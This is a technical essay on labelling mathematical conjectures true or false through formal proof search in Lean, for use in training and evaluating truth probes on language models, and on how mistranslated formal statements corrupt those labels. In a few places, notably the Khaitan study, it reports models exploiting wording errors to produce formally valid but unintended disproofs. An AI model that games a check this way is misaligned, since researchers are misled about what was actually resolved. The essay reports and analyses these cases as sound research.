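Lean, Isabelle and Rocq all have tools that look for a counterexample before anyone attempts a proof. Lean's Plausible library tests a statement on random values, 100 by default. Isabelle's Quickcheck turns the statement into executable code and runs it on random or small inputs. Isabelle's Nitpick uses a solver for logical constraints to search small finite models, so it can handle some statements that can't be executed. Rocq's QuickChick also tests random values, but the user may have to write the generator that supplies them.

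These tools would quickly find a counterexample for n² + n + 41, because the formula also fails at 41, 44 and 49. They would almost certainly miss the failure at 550,172. A run that finds no counterexample doesn't prove the statement. In that case Plausible closes the goal much as `sorry` does, so the axiom list shows that the theorem has no real proof. If a tool does find a counterexample, the researcher still has to use it to prove the negation in the proof assistant, as in the proof above with n = 40, before labeling the statement false.

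Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Disprove*, argue that random testing and constraint solving work poorly in much of mathematics, and that language models could do better with more practice. Most training data for provers consists of true statements. To make practice problems, the researchers removed one hypothesis from each of many theorems with known proofs. For example, they would change a theorem that H₁ and H₂ together imply C into the statement that H₂ alone implies C. The model's task is then to find an x that satisfies H₂ but not C. This produced about 575,000 problems from about 322,000 theorems.

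Removing a hypothesis doesn't always make a theorem false. For example, one natural proof of "if n is even, then n² + n is even" uses the hypothesis to show that n² is even, so that n² + n is the sum of two even numbers and therefore even. But the conclusion also holds for odd n. Li and colleagues filtered out hypotheses that the original proof never used, which helps, but this example would pass their filter. Labelling all 575,000 statements "false" because of how they were made would therefore introduce an unknown number of errors.

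The training used two small models, one to propose a counterexample x and one to write the Lean proof. Any x that refutes the shortened statement must violate the removed hypothesis, H₁, because otherwise the original theorem would apply to it. The models therefore got partial credit for proving that x violates H₁, even if the full disproof failed. On 3,000 held-out validation problems, the trained models refuted about 49% at the first attempt and 54% within nine. Without partial credit, the figures were 43% and 47%. The statements they didn't refute may be true, or they may be false with a disproof the models couldn't find.

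On the first attempt, the trained models solved 222 of 1,058 problems translated from textbooks of counterexamples, while the best existing prover solved 127. Within nine attempts they solved 302, still under a third. The models were very small by current standards, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and the researchers report that the larger one often got simple calculations wrong.

### Searching for both proofs at once

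A labeller who doesn't know whether a statement P is true has to divide the proof search between P and ¬P. The obvious plan is to try P first, then ¬P if that fails. *Towards Automated Formal Verification of Backend Systems with LLMs* (2025) describes a software-checking pipeline that works this way and sends a person any cases that neither search settles.

Trying to prove a statement P until the budget runs out, and only then trying to disprove it, wastes attempts when P is false. Suppose the budget is 100 attempts per side, and a false statement has a disproof that takes three attempts to find. Trying P first takes 103 attempts, while alternating between the two sides takes six. For a true statement with an equally easy proof, alternating takes five attempts instead of three. If the total budget is fixed, trying P first also leaves fewer attempts for disproofs, so the finished set will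 contain fewer "false" labels than it could have.

*DeepSeek-Prover* (2024) searched for a proof of each statement and a proof of its negation in parallel, when this method was still fairly new. It used a model to translate a large number of problems into Lean, and many of the resulting statements were expected to be false. Both searches stopped as soon as either one found a proof.

Later systems mix the two searches more closely. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that fills in the truth value itself and revises it as it works. One example is an Erdős problem from 1996 about two sets, the numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 and the numbers whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The question is whether the sums of one number from each set make up a positive share of the whole numbers, in the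 sense of lower density. The agent's stored drafts included one that set the answer to `True` and left the hard step as `sorry`, and another that set it to `False`. The final proof shows that the answer is no. The agent could also send a smaller goal to AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover, which returned a proof, a disproof or a failure message. Unlike a failure message, a disproof meant that the agent should abandon that approach.

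This agent settled 9 of 353 Erdős statements and 44 of 492 conjectures about integer sequences. A few months later, general-purpose models with simple tools did much better on the same 492 conjectures, and Adamczewski's experiments together settled 160. On Adamczewski and Bloom's harder set of Erdős problems, only one of five AI systems settled any with a budget of $300 per problem, and it scored 3%.

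Some of these verdicts are wrong for the conjecture people had in mind, and this tends to happen when the verdict is the one that is easier to prove. A single overlooked case is enough to refute an "every n" claim. In the mailing-list thread *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures* (Adamczewski, 2026), D. S. McNeil pointed to a conjecture about every positive integer that a model had "disproved" by taking n = 0, because the Lean version included zero. A "there exists" claim can instead get a spurious proof. One conjecture said that a known sequence matches another one, from a published figure, after some shift. The Lean version defined the second sequence as a copy of the first, so a shift of zero worked. Adamczewski advises scepticism about any conjecture settled for less than $5, and both of these results cost less than that. So did the disproofs above about prime factors and Sierpiński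 numbers, at $4 and $3. The prime-factor disproof is short enough to check by hand, so a low price is a reason to read the statement rather than discard the label.

### Nine of 87 conjectures

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) report a case where the disproofs are better supported than the proofs. They had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, the study of curved shapes through differential equations. The model chose problems it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving, half of them obscure and half moderately well known, and gave a probability for each. From 12 August to 1 September 2026, the same model family worked on all 100 with access to the literature, computing tools and parallel copies of itself. A separate copy had to check any claimed solution, and each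 solution had to be formalized as a Lean proof.

The researchers then removed 13 problems. Eight already had solutions when the model stated its probabilities, three had no clear true-or-false reading, and in two the model had exploited a mistake in the wording. The model resolved nine of the other 87, or 10.3%. Its probabilities averaged 61.7%, which would have meant about 54 solutions. It was somewhat better at ranking the conjectures than at estimating their probabilities. Four of the nine it resolved were among the 17 it had rated at 75% or more, although this could be due to chance, according to a test that treats related problems as a group. A labeller might use such probabilities to decide how to divide search effort, but would still need to do the search.

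The Lean files cover 13 problems, the nine and four others. Mathlib lacks much of what geometric analysis depends on, such as the theory of varifolds, which are generalised surfaces. Where a proof needed a missing result, the file includes it as a named hypothesis. The study's abstract mentions this for "a couple of questions", but its appendix lists assumed results for eight of the nine. The ninth builds standard formulas into its definitions. For the other eight, the kernel has checked that the conclusion follows *if* the assumed facts hold. If P is the conjecture and H the assumed fact, this check supports labelling "H implies P" as true. Labelling P itself also requires trusting the literature for H and the transcription of H into Lean.

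The researchers describe four counterexamples as essentially unconditional and call them the strongest evidence in the study. One refutes the conjecture that a certain weighted surface area, which counts regions far from the origin less, is below 2 for every closed convex body in any dimension. A nine-dimensional cube with sides of length 4.8, centred on the origin, has the value 18 × e^(−36/25) × erf(6/5)⁸ ≈ 2.01, where erf is a standard function from probability theory. Checking this takes a formula and careful rounding. The file for a different conjecture, about varifolds, constructs one explicit example and proves the required properties directly, so the proof doesn't need the missing general theory.

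None of the four is among the nine, however. The model had found the cube while still compiling its list. Other researchers had already refuted another conjecture, and the Lean file checks only the decisive calculation from their argument. The remaining two had faulty wording. One conjecture is that every solution of an equation with a parameter a must be quadratic, but the researchers' version accidentally allowed a = 0. The equation then holds for every function, so the model's counterexample, ½(x² + y²) + x⁴, was formally correct. In the other, the researchers had left out a condition, and the model's example violated it. Both disproofs are unconditional, but both would mislabel the intended conjecture. The study therefore supports the limited claim that a counterexample requires less from a library than a general theorem does, because only one object needs to have the right properties.

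### Making false statements, and the cues they leave

Choosing a truth probe requires both statements labeled true and statements labeled false, but most published mathematical statements are true. There are three main ways to get false ones. Each can leave a surface cue, a feature of the wording that correlates with the label, and a probe that detects the cue will appear to detect truth.

The easiest way to get a false statement is to negate a proved one, but the word "not" then becomes a cue to the label. Suppose a rule ignores the mathematics and calls a sentence false if it contains "not" and true otherwise. The rule is right about both the original statement and its negation if the original was proved, and wrong about both if it was disproved. Its accuracy is therefore the share of originals that were proved, which is 100% for a set built from theorems alone. In the Equational Theories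 Project, nearly all the implications are false, so a rule that calls a sentence *true* whenever it contains "does not imply" would score about 98%.

Negating equal numbers of proved and disproved statements lowers the accuracy of a rule that labels every negated statement false to 50%. Rewording the negations alone doesn't work. "It is not the case that n² + n is even for every n" can become "n² + n is odd for some n", but then the words "some" and "every" distinguish the false sentences from the true ones.

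A researcher can instead alter a true statement and prove the negation of the altered version. For example, "n² + n + 41 is prime for every n from 0 to 39" is true, but changing 39 to 40 makes it false. The two sentences are nearly identical, so they give a probe few superficial cues. Removing a hypothesis, as Li and colleagues did, leaves a stronger cue because the false versions are shorter and have fewer conditions.

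Questions with a numerical answer can also supply false statements. Lin and colleagues put different candidate answers into a single Lean statement. If a proof shows that some quantity equals 3, one more line of arithmetic proves that it doesn't equal 6, so each correct answer can yield many false statements. The researcher should still write that line, because failing to prove the statement with 6 doesn't show that it is false. If the wrong answers are random, the numbers can become a cue, since 7,313 looks out of place where the true answer is 12. Lin and colleagues also use wrong answers given by a weaker model, which are harder to spot.

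Any alteration that makes a well-known theorem false may also make it less familiar to the model. The true version appears many times in the training data and the altered version hardly ever does, so a probe could learn to recognise familiar sentences instead of true ones.

Disproved conjectures avoid most of this, because a person wrote them and thought they might be true. They are also the statements most likely to separate truth from what people believe. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample, found with Claude Fable 5, to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known claim about when a system of polynomials can be inverted. *Formal Conjectures* already contained a Lean version of the conjecture, and a formal proof confirmed that the counterexample disproves it. The wording could not have hinted at the answer, because nobody knew the answer at the time.

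A collection may reword a question after it is solved, though. *Formal Conjectures* changes a yes/no question from P to ¬P if the answer turns out to be no. A researcher who collected its solved questions would therefore get only true statements, with a negation sign on each one whose original form was false. Using the earlier version of the file avoids this problem.

Conjectures also reflect the habits of the people who make them. Adamczewski's results include proofs of at least ten conjectures by Peter Bala that two terms of a sequence leave the same remainder when divided by some number, usually a power of a prime. They also include disproofs of two conjectures by Zhi-Wei Sun that give a supposedly complete list of exceptions to a rule, such as "only for n = 1, 4 and 6". A probe trained on these could learn to associate remainders with "true" and complete lists of exceptions with "false".

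The date of the disproof also matters. If a conjecture was disproved long ago, the model has read about the disproof, and what people now believe about the conjecture matches the truth.

Combining the three sources weakens each cue. To check whether any remain, the researcher can train a classifier on the words and length of each sentence, without the model's activations, and test it on sentences it hasn't seen. If it beats chance, the words and length help predict the label, and a probe could score well by using the same cues.

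## What happens to statements that are neither proved nor disproved?

If a search finds neither a proof nor a disproof, the statement gets no label, which is what usually happens with open conjectures. The model that Khaitan and colleagues tested failed to resolve 78 of their 87 conjectures. If a researcher drops the unlabeled statements, only those a prover could settle remain, and a truth probe may do much better or worse on them than on the dropped ones.

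### Why a search finds nothing

Often a statement is unresolved because the search stopped too early. Adamczewski and Bloom ran GPT-6 Astra several times on the same Erdős problems. It disproved the conjecture about nearly two-colourable graphs in all six attempts, for $47 to $271 each. It proved the Erdős–Sós conjecture, that a graph with enough edges contains every tree of a given size, in only one of three attempts, for $363. The main run, which allowed one attempt and $300, left that conjecture unresolved.

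The library may also lack the theory that a proof needs. A model that has found a correct argument must then rebuild standard results in Lean, which Adamczewski and Bloom note can take more work than formalizing the argument itself. *AutoformBench* (2026), a benchmark for advanced mathematics in Lean, instructs the solver to build missing theory instead of stopping, and prompts an agent to keep working if it gives up before using a tenth of its budget. If the library lacks the definitions too, a researcher may be unable to write the statement at all, in which case it never enters the collection and isn't counted as unresolved.

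Other statements are too hard for current provers. Khaitan and colleagues' model estimated a 90% chance that it would settle a conjecture about minimal hypersurfaces, which are higher-dimensional relatives of soap films. It reduced the conjecture to a family of inequalities but could not prove them.

Finally, the statement may be independent of the axioms, meaning that they neither prove nor refute it. The standard example is the continuum hypothesis, which says that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Kurt Gödel showed around 1940 that the usual axioms of set theory cannot refute it, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that they cannot prove it. Both results assume that the axioms are consistent. Lean's logic is somewhat stronger than those axioms but doesn't decide the question either, so no amount of searching would produce a label.

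Unresolved statements are rarely known to be independent, meaning that Lean's axioms can neither prove nor refute them. Adamczewski and Bloom mention independence only as a possibility, and the one problem they single out is the Hadwiger–Nelson problem about colouring the plane. If a claim like Goldbach's conjecture were false, a counterexample would disprove it, so a proof that it is independent would show that it is true, although Lean could not certify that label.

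The log entry for an exhausted budget is the same whichever of these reasons applies, so "unresolved" describes the search rather than the statement, and it holds only for the date, model and budget of that search.

### How many statements get a label

Coverage, the share of statements that a search resolves, depends heavily on who chose the statements and why. For FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom picked 68 conjectures from 652 open problems for their interest and apparent difficulty. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a $300 limit, 72 hours of working time and an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, or 3%. It also disproved a third, but the disproof did not count because it cost $405.

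Later, less systematic attempts with larger budgets and different setups raised the total from two to five. They included 172 completed attempts on 56 of the other conjectures, two to five on each, and none of these succeeded. The main run cost roughly $20,000, and all the attempts together cost more than $220,000.

Some of the 56 turned out to be within reach. By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, listed 17 of the 68 conjectures on its website as solved by someone. Many of those solutions came from the 722 papers that OpenAI had released that month, which OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes to an internal model. GPT-6 Astra had not resolved 12 of the 17 in these attempts. Only seven of the conjectures it had not resolved lie outside the group of 56, so at least five of the 12 must belong to it.

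OEIS Open, Adamczewski's benchmark of 492 conjectures about integer sequences, has much higher coverage. With one attempt and $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147, or 30%, while GPT-5.5 resolved 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%. On a random subset of 100, with a limit of $200, Claude Fable 5 resolved 44%. The conjectures are easier partly because of how they were selected. Tsoukalas and colleagues, who assembled them, started from 2,649 and had a model choose 500 that were interesting, not famous, and good candidates for automated proof.

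*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) avoids that kind of choice by drawing 200 recent mathematics papers at random and taking one conjecture from each. The researchers gave each conjecture to GPT-5.6 Sol, then gave the unresolved ones to the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, and those still unresolved to GPT-6 Astra Pro. The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs, and about 84% of these passed a review by another copy of the model. No proof assistant checked these results, so they are not trusted labels. But they suggest that a prover could settle a fair share of ordinary new conjectures if it could also formalize the arguments.

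### The labelled statements are not typical

Resolved statements are easier than unresolved ones, almost by definition, and the difference can be large. In Khaitan and colleagues' results, the model resolved three of the eight conjectures it rated 80% to 89% likely to be resolved, and three of the 61 it rated below 70%.

The mix of proofs and counterexamples changes with the effort spent. In Jenne and colleagues' first pass, the cheapest model proposed 49 counterexamples and 33 proofs. In the third pass, on conjectures that had survived the first two, the strongest model proposed 6 counterexamples and 11 proofs. Labels from the first pass alone would therefore be about 60% "false", and labels from the third pass alone about 35%. Of the counterexamples from the first two passes that survived review, about 60% were "off-the-shelf", meaning examples that a specialist would try first. Some worked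 because the conjecture was missing a condition, so badly stated conjectures are probably overrepresented among the labels.

The conjectures are also unevenly spread across topics. Zhi-Wei Sun proposed 37% of the OEIS Open conjectures. For 47% of them, the OEIS entry for the sequence lists no references or links. Few people can have an opinion about such a conjecture, so it is a poor test of whether a probe follows the truth or popular belief.

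Labeling only the statements that a prover settles can also completely hide the fact that a probe has found the wrong feature. For example, the model might have a feature that represents "a prover of today's strength could prove this". It would be positive on every statement the prover proved and negative on every statement it disproved, so it would match every label. It would differ from the truth only on true statements that the prover can't prove. None of those has a label, so adding more labels from the same prover would never expose the error.

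### How far the unlabelled statements could move the result

Suppose a search resolves 30% of a collection, and a candidate probe is right on 95% of the resolved statements. Let u be its accuracy on the unresolved ones, which nobody can measure. Its accuracy on the whole collection is

0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × u = 0.285 + 0.70u.

The candidate's overall accuracy could be anywhere from 28.5%, if it is wrong on every unresolved statement (u = 0), to 98.5%, if it is right on all of them (u = 1). The labels alone can't narrow this range.

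The range is 70 points wide because 70% of the statements have no label, and its width doesn't depend on the measured 95%. Raising coverage to 44%, the best result on the OEIS subset, would give a range of 41.8% to 97.8%. Even 90% coverage would leave a range of 85.5% to 95.5%. A larger collection with the same coverage would not narrow the range. With 147 labels, the sampling error in the measured 95% is about 3.5 points either way. Ten times as many labels would reduce that error to about 1 point, but the range would still be 70 points wide.

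These extremes are unlikely for most probes, though the hypothetical "a prover could prove this" feature comes close to the lower extreme if most unresolved statements are true. The bound shows how much of any narrower estimate comes from an assumption about the unresolved statements.

Choosing between two candidate probes is easier than measuring the accuracy of either one, because a researcher can count their disagreements without labels. Suppose a prover resolves 30% of the statements, and probe X is right on 95% of those while probe Y is right on 80%. This puts X ahead by 0.30 × 15 = 4.5 points over the whole collection. Only disagreements on the unresolved statements can change this gap, because where the probes agree, both are right or both are wrong. If they disagree on 5% of the unresolved statements, the gap can change by at most 0.70 × 5 = 3.5 points, so X is better overall by between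 1 and 8 points. If they disagree on 20%, the gap can change by up to 14 points, and Y could be ahead. The calculation is most useful when the probes disagree mainly on statements that a prover can settle.

### Counting unresolved statements as false

Marking the unresolved statements false would give every statement a label, but it would label both Goldbach's conjecture and its negation false, which is a contradiction. It would also favour a probe that detects what the prover can prove over one that detects truth. Suppose a prover proves 15 of 100 statements, disproves 15, and leaves 70 unresolved, of which 40 are true. If the researcher marks all 70 false, 40 of the 100 labels are wrong. A perfect truth probe then scores 60%, while a probe that perfectly detects whether this prover could prove a statement scores 100%.

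A rule that labels unproved statements false would have marked the Erdős–Sós conjecture false after the main run of FrontierMath Erdős, but further attempts proved it.

The opposite shortcut is to mark a conjecture true if it has survived long enough. One of the 68 dates from 1931, and Erdős called it "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of n positive whole numbers in which no two different subsets have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4, 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. After 95 years, GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that the largest number can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2ⁿ. Labelling the conjecture "true" because of its age would have recorded only what mathematicians expected, which was wrong.

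### Leaving them out, searching longer or weighting

Researchers can leave out the unresolved statements without adding wrong labels, as long as they report the coverage and claim accuracy only for statements the prover could settle. They can also check whether a probe's accuracy on the labelled statements falls as the cost of the proof rises. Adamczewski, for example, published the cost of each of the 100 most expensive OEIS resolutions, up to $130. If accuracy does fall, it is probably lower still on statements that remain unsettled at every budget tried so far.

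Researchers can also record a probe's outputs on unresolved statements now and score them once the statements are proved or disproved. The 17 solved Erdős problems would suit this test because none of the models that Epoch AI had evaluated by 29 October can have been trained on the solutions. The latest training cutoff among those models is June 2026, before any of the problems were solved.

A longer search raises coverage slowly. On OEIS Open, each tenfold increase in spending resolved roughly ten percentage points more of the conjectures. If that rate held, going from 44% to 100% would take 5.6 more tenfold increases, or about $80 million per conjecture. The trend may not continue that far, and some conjectures may have no proof or disproof. Better models have helped more than bigger budgets. Tsoukalas and colleagues' system resolved 9% of the same conjectures in May, and Claude Opus 4.8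 resolved 30% in August at a similar cost of around $10 per success. With better models or bigger budgets, the search still settles the easiest remaining statements first, so resolving more of them reduces the selection problem but doesn't remove it.

Weighting is meant to correct for the prover resolving some kinds of statements more often than others. A resolved statement that had a 10% chance of being resolved stands for ten like it, so it gets a weight of 1/0.1 = 10. Suppose a collection has 100 easy statements, of which the prover resolves 50, and 100 hard ones, of which it resolves 10. A probe is right on 48 of the resolved easy statements and 7 of the resolved hard ones, so its unweighted accuracy is 55/60, or 92%. The easy statements get a weight of 2 and the hard ones a weight of 10, so the weighted accuracy is (48 × 2 + 7 × 10)/(50 × 2 + 10 × 10) = 166/200, or 83%.

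The correction needs good estimates of how likely the prover is to resolve each statement, and models give poor ones. Khaitan and colleagues' model rated 42 conjectures between 50% and 59%, with an average of 52.5%, but resolved only two of them. A researcher who trusted the ratings would give each of those two a weight of about 2, while the actual success rate gives a weight of 21. The order of the ratings is more useful, since a resolved conjecture had a higher rating than an unresolved one about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A researcher could therefore group statements by rating and use the success rate in each group, but the accuracy for the lowest group would then be measured on only two statements.

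Weighting also assumes that resolved and unresolved statements of the same estimated difficulty are otherwise alike. The feature "a prover could prove this" violates that assumption because it matches the truth label of every resolved statement, whatever its difficulty. Weighting can't help where the prover resolves nothing. For example, there were no labelled statements to weight among the 56 Erdős conjectures that remained unresolved after 172 attempts.

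### A third class

A probe can have a "neither" class alongside "true" and "false". Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue for this because a model often has too little information to support either a statement or its negation. A standard linear probe can't express this, because a score of 0.5 may mean that the model is uncertain or only that the probe is bad at telling true statements from false ones.

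Contrast-consistent search has the same limitation. Suppose a probe assigns a probability of 0.1 to Goldbach's conjecture and 0.1 to its negation, to indicate that the model has little support for either. The consistency term is (0.1 − 0.9)² = 0.64 and the confidence term is 0.1² = 0.01, for a loss of 0.65. Assigning 1 to either statement and 0 to the other gives a loss of zero, so training favors a firm verdict even where the model may not have one.

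Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad train three linear classifiers, one each to separate true, false and "neither" statements from the rest, then convert the three scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The classifiers use every token instead of only the last, since "The city of Riga is in" has no truth value until the next word. They also use conformal prediction, which replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers. Examples with known labels determine how large the set must be to contain the right answer with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

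The tests of the three-way probe covered 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, using statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. The "neither" statements were about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently labelled these true or false, even when conformal prediction allowed them to abstain. The three-way probe did better and also transferred better between subjects. Its directions for "true" and "false" were not opposites, as they would be on a single axis. They scored 1.93 on a measure that is 1 when two directions lie on one line and 2 when they are fully separate.

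The "neither" class here means that the model lacks information, which is different from a statement being unresolved. Goldbach's conjecture is either true or false, and a model has read a great deal about it. A classifier trained on invented cities might only be detecting unfamiliar names, and Goldbach's conjecture contains none. The researchers want tests with more natural examples of unknown facts. Conformal prediction has a related weakness because its guarantee holds only if new statements resemble the ones used to calibrate it. Calibrating it on resolved statements therefore gives no guarantee for unresolved ones.

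Labeling unresolved conjectures "neither" would also produce labels that go out of date. At least 17 of the 68 Erdős conjectures would have needed a new label within about two months. When choosing between candidates, a verdict of "neither" is best treated as an abstention. A probe that abstains on every hard statement avoids errors on those statements but gives no information about them.

In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when "neither" statements are wrongly labelled as true. They used 21 open models and the same kind of probe and subjects. They first trained the probe to separate true statements from everything else. Then they relabelled some of the "neither" statements as true, retrained the probe, and counted how many actually true statements it had accepted before but now rejected.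 They compared invented statements with ones from well-known fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean".

In almost every case, the retrained probes rejected under 10% of the statements accepted before retraining. On medicines and word meanings, relabelling invented statements often caused more rejections than relabelling fictional ones. The models' own answers changed much more. When the researchers put 100 of the relabelled statements before a question, the models often stopped accepting more than half of the true statements they had accepted without the added text.

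The probe was less stable in an earlier version of the analysis, which used 16 models. Relabelling invented statements changed 4.8% of its classifications of statements about cities and 40.6% of those about word meanings. The low figures in the later version may therefore depend on details of the setup. In both versions, unfamiliar statements tended to disrupt the probe more than familiar ones. If the same holds for mathematics, wrongly labelling hundreds of obscure conjectures about integer sequences would distort a probe more than wrongly labelling famous ones such as Goldbach's. This is a guess, because neither Dies and colleagues nor Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used mathematical conjectures.

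## How often does the formal statement say something else?

The kernel checks only the formal statement, so a correct proof can still give the English sentence the wrong label if the formal statement is a mistranslation, meaning that it says something different from the English. One audit found 14 mistranslations among 100 statements. Other counts range from under 4% to more than half, depending on whose translations people checked and how.

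### Three traps in Lean

Lean requires every function to return a value for every input. The natural numbers include no negative numbers, so subtraction stops at zero, and 2 − 5 is 0. This breaks the school identity a − b + b = a:

```lean
theorem sub_add_fails : ¬ ∀ a b : ℕ, a - b + b = a := by
  intro h
  have h25 : 2 - 5 + 5 = 2 := h 2 5
  norm_num at h25
```

The proof applies the identity to a = 2 and b = 5, where Lean computes 0 + 5 = 5. The label "false" is correct for this Lean statement but not for the school identity. The Lean statement would be true if the translator used ℤ, the integers, instead of ℕ.

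Division has a similar convention. Mathlib sets x/0 = 0 for every real x. On paper, no real number x satisfies 1/x = 0, because 1/0 has no meaning. In Lean, x = 0 is a solution:

```lean
theorem one_over_x : ∃ x : ℝ, 1 / x = 0 := ⟨0, by norm_num⟩
```

The third trap is a hypothesis that can never hold. If x is a real number and 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 9 × 5 = 45, so the claim that 3^(x+2) = 51 is false. But suppose the translator makes x a natural number:

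```lean
theorem wrong_value (x : ℕ) (h : 3 ^ x = 5) : 3 ^ (x + 2) = 51 := by
  rcases x with _ | x
  · norm_num at h
  · rw [pow_succ] at h
    omega
```

Lean accepts this. The proof splits into x = 0, where 3^x is 1, and x ≥ 1, where 3^x is a multiple of 3. Neither can equal 5, so the hypothesis is contradictory, and anything follows from a contradiction. The example is modelled on a case in *FaithformBench* in which someone had changed a correct 45 to 51. A translation model called Kimina made x a real number in the correct version but a natural number in the false one, which made the false claim provable.

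### What goes wrong in real translations

*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) sorts mistranslations by what has changed in the statement. Its categories are useful, though most of the cases below come from people who found or repaired the errors themselves.

One kind of error is a change in the order of "for every" and "there is". Erdős problem 944 asks whether, for every k ≥ 4 and r ≥ 1, there is a graph that needs exactly k colours and has certain further properties. The first Lean version in *Formal Conjectures* fixed the set of vertices before k and r, so the claim had to hold for every set of vertices. No graph on three vertices needs four colours, so the answer was trivially "no".

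A quantifier error doesn't always make the label wrong. The Kepler conjecture is that equal balls can fill at most π/√18, or about 74%, of space. Kallel and El Louadi cite a 2017 note by Scharf on the blueprint for the conjecture's formal proof. The blueprint bounds the density inside a ball of radius r by π/√18 + c/r, where c may depend on the arrangement. The intended statement has a single c for all arrangements. The usual conjecture follows from either version, because c/r shrinks to zero for any one arrangement as r grows.

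Missing conditions are easier to overlook, because mathematicians often leave them unwritten. In one of his open problems, Ben Green asks whether, for any two sets A and B of whole numbers up to N with at least N^0.49 members each, some sum of a member of A and a member of B must be composite. He meant the question for large N. The Lean version covered every N ≥ 1, so a labeller would have marked this open question "false" because of N = 1, where A = B = {1} gives only the sum 2, which is prime.

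In a more advanced case, described in *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026), a prover of the same name quickly disproved the Lean version of the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions. The prover runs a language model in a loop with feedback from Lean. The conjecture is, roughly, that any smooth four-dimensional space with the general shape of a sphere is a sphere. The Lean version lacked the Hausdorff condition, which requires any two points to have non-overlapping neighbourhoods, so spaces that geometers routinely exclude counted as counterexamples.

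Some translators knowingly omit a condition. In OpenAI's October collection, a manuscript on hyperbolic groups requires a two-dimensional complex, but the Lean version omits "two-dimensional". *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges this in the accompanying notes.

A formal statement can also cover too few cases. Qiu and colleagues describe a statistics theorem about sums of random increments, each with an average of zero given everything known before it. The Lean version also required each increment to be known one step in advance. A quantity known in advance equals its expected value, so each increment had to be zero, and the theorem, though correct, covered only sums of zeros.

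Custom definitions are another source of error. A group has polynomial growth if the number of elements reachable in n steps is at most C × n^d for some constants C and d. The Lean definition in *Formal Conjectures* required this for every natural number n, including 0. When n = 0 and d ≥ 1, the bound is zero, but one element, the identity, is always reachable. The definition therefore excluded the grid of integer pairs, which has polynomial growth.

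Kallel and El Louadi recommend using library definitions where they exist, because many people have already checked them. But a library definition can be the wrong one for the problem. Erdős problem 274 asks whether pieces of different sizes can cover a group exactly. The original Lean version used Mathlib's general notion of a partition, which for subgroups requires the pieces to generate the group, not to cover it. In arithmetic modulo 6, {0, 3} and {0, 2, 4} together generate every number, but neither contains 1 or 5. The corrected version uses a custom definition.

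Finally, the translation may state a different problem. Moalla and colleagues found that the Lean versions of Erdős problems 566 and 567 used the size Ramsey number, which counts edges, but Erdős asked about the ordinary Ramsey number, which counts vertices.

### Two statements repaired before proof

Moalla and colleagues ran h1 on 236 statements that *Formal Conjectures* listed as open, and it settled eight. Two of the eight came from *Written on the Wall II*, a list of graph theory conjectures, and the researchers had to correct both before h1 proved them.

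Conjecture 100 bounds the independence number of a connected graph, which is the size of the largest set of vertices with no edges between them. The bound is

⌈(L + ½D)/2⌉

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. L is the largest independence number of any vertex's neighbourhood. D is the square root of the sum of the squared degrees in the *complement*, the graph that has an edge exactly where the original has none. The Lean version took D from the original graph instead.

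A star with ten leaves, which is one central vertex joined to ten others, shows the difference. Its independence number is 10, because no two leaves are joined, and L is also 10. The distributed version of the conjecture uses the degrees in the star, where the centre has degree 10 and each leaf has degree 1, so D = √110 ≈ 10.5. This gives a bound of 8, which is below the independence number, so the distributed version is false. The repaired version uses the degrees in the complement, where each leaf has degree 9 and the centre has degree 0, so D = √810 ≈ 28.5 and the bound is 13. h1 proved the repaired version for every connected graph. A labeller who disproved the distributed version with a star would have labelled a true conjecture false.

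The other statement, conjecture 314, is that if a connected triangle-free graph has no long induced path, all its minimal total dominating sets have the same size. An induced path is one with no extra edges between its vertices. A set is total dominating if every vertex of the graph has a neighbour in it. The Lean version measured the paths with the wrong quantity. Moalla and colleagues corrected it to the number of vertices in the largest induced path, and h1 proved the corrected statement.

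### Erdős problem 741

Unlike the errors above, Problem 741 has no clear correction, because the English sentence has several reasonable meanings. For a set A of whole numbers, let A + A be the set of all sums of two members. The first part of the problem is whether, if A + A has positive density, one can always split A into two parts, A₁ and A₂, such that A₁ + A₁ and A₂ + A₂ both have positive density.

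The density of a set S describes the share of the numbers from 1 to N that belong to S as N grows. If that share approaches a limit, the limit is the exact density. The upper density is the largest value that the share keeps coming arbitrarily close to, however large N gets, and the lower density is the smallest.

A set's upper and lower densities can differ. Take the numbers with an odd number of binary digits, which are 1, 4 to 7, 16 to 31 and so on. They make up 21 of the first 31 positive integers, or 68%. There are none from 32 to 63, so they make up only 21 of the first 63, or 33%. The share keeps swinging between about two thirds and one third, so the set has upper density 2/3, lower density 1/3 and no exact density.

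The system built by Tsoukalas and colleagues produced the opposite verdicts on problem 741 mentioned earlier. Adamczewski and Bloom report that it answered no for exact density and yes for upper density, and that the question is still open for lower density. The two answers are consistent because exact density is a stricter condition. It requires the shares of both parts to converge, which can fail even if both keep returning to a positive value. The Erdős problems website now marks 741 as solved.

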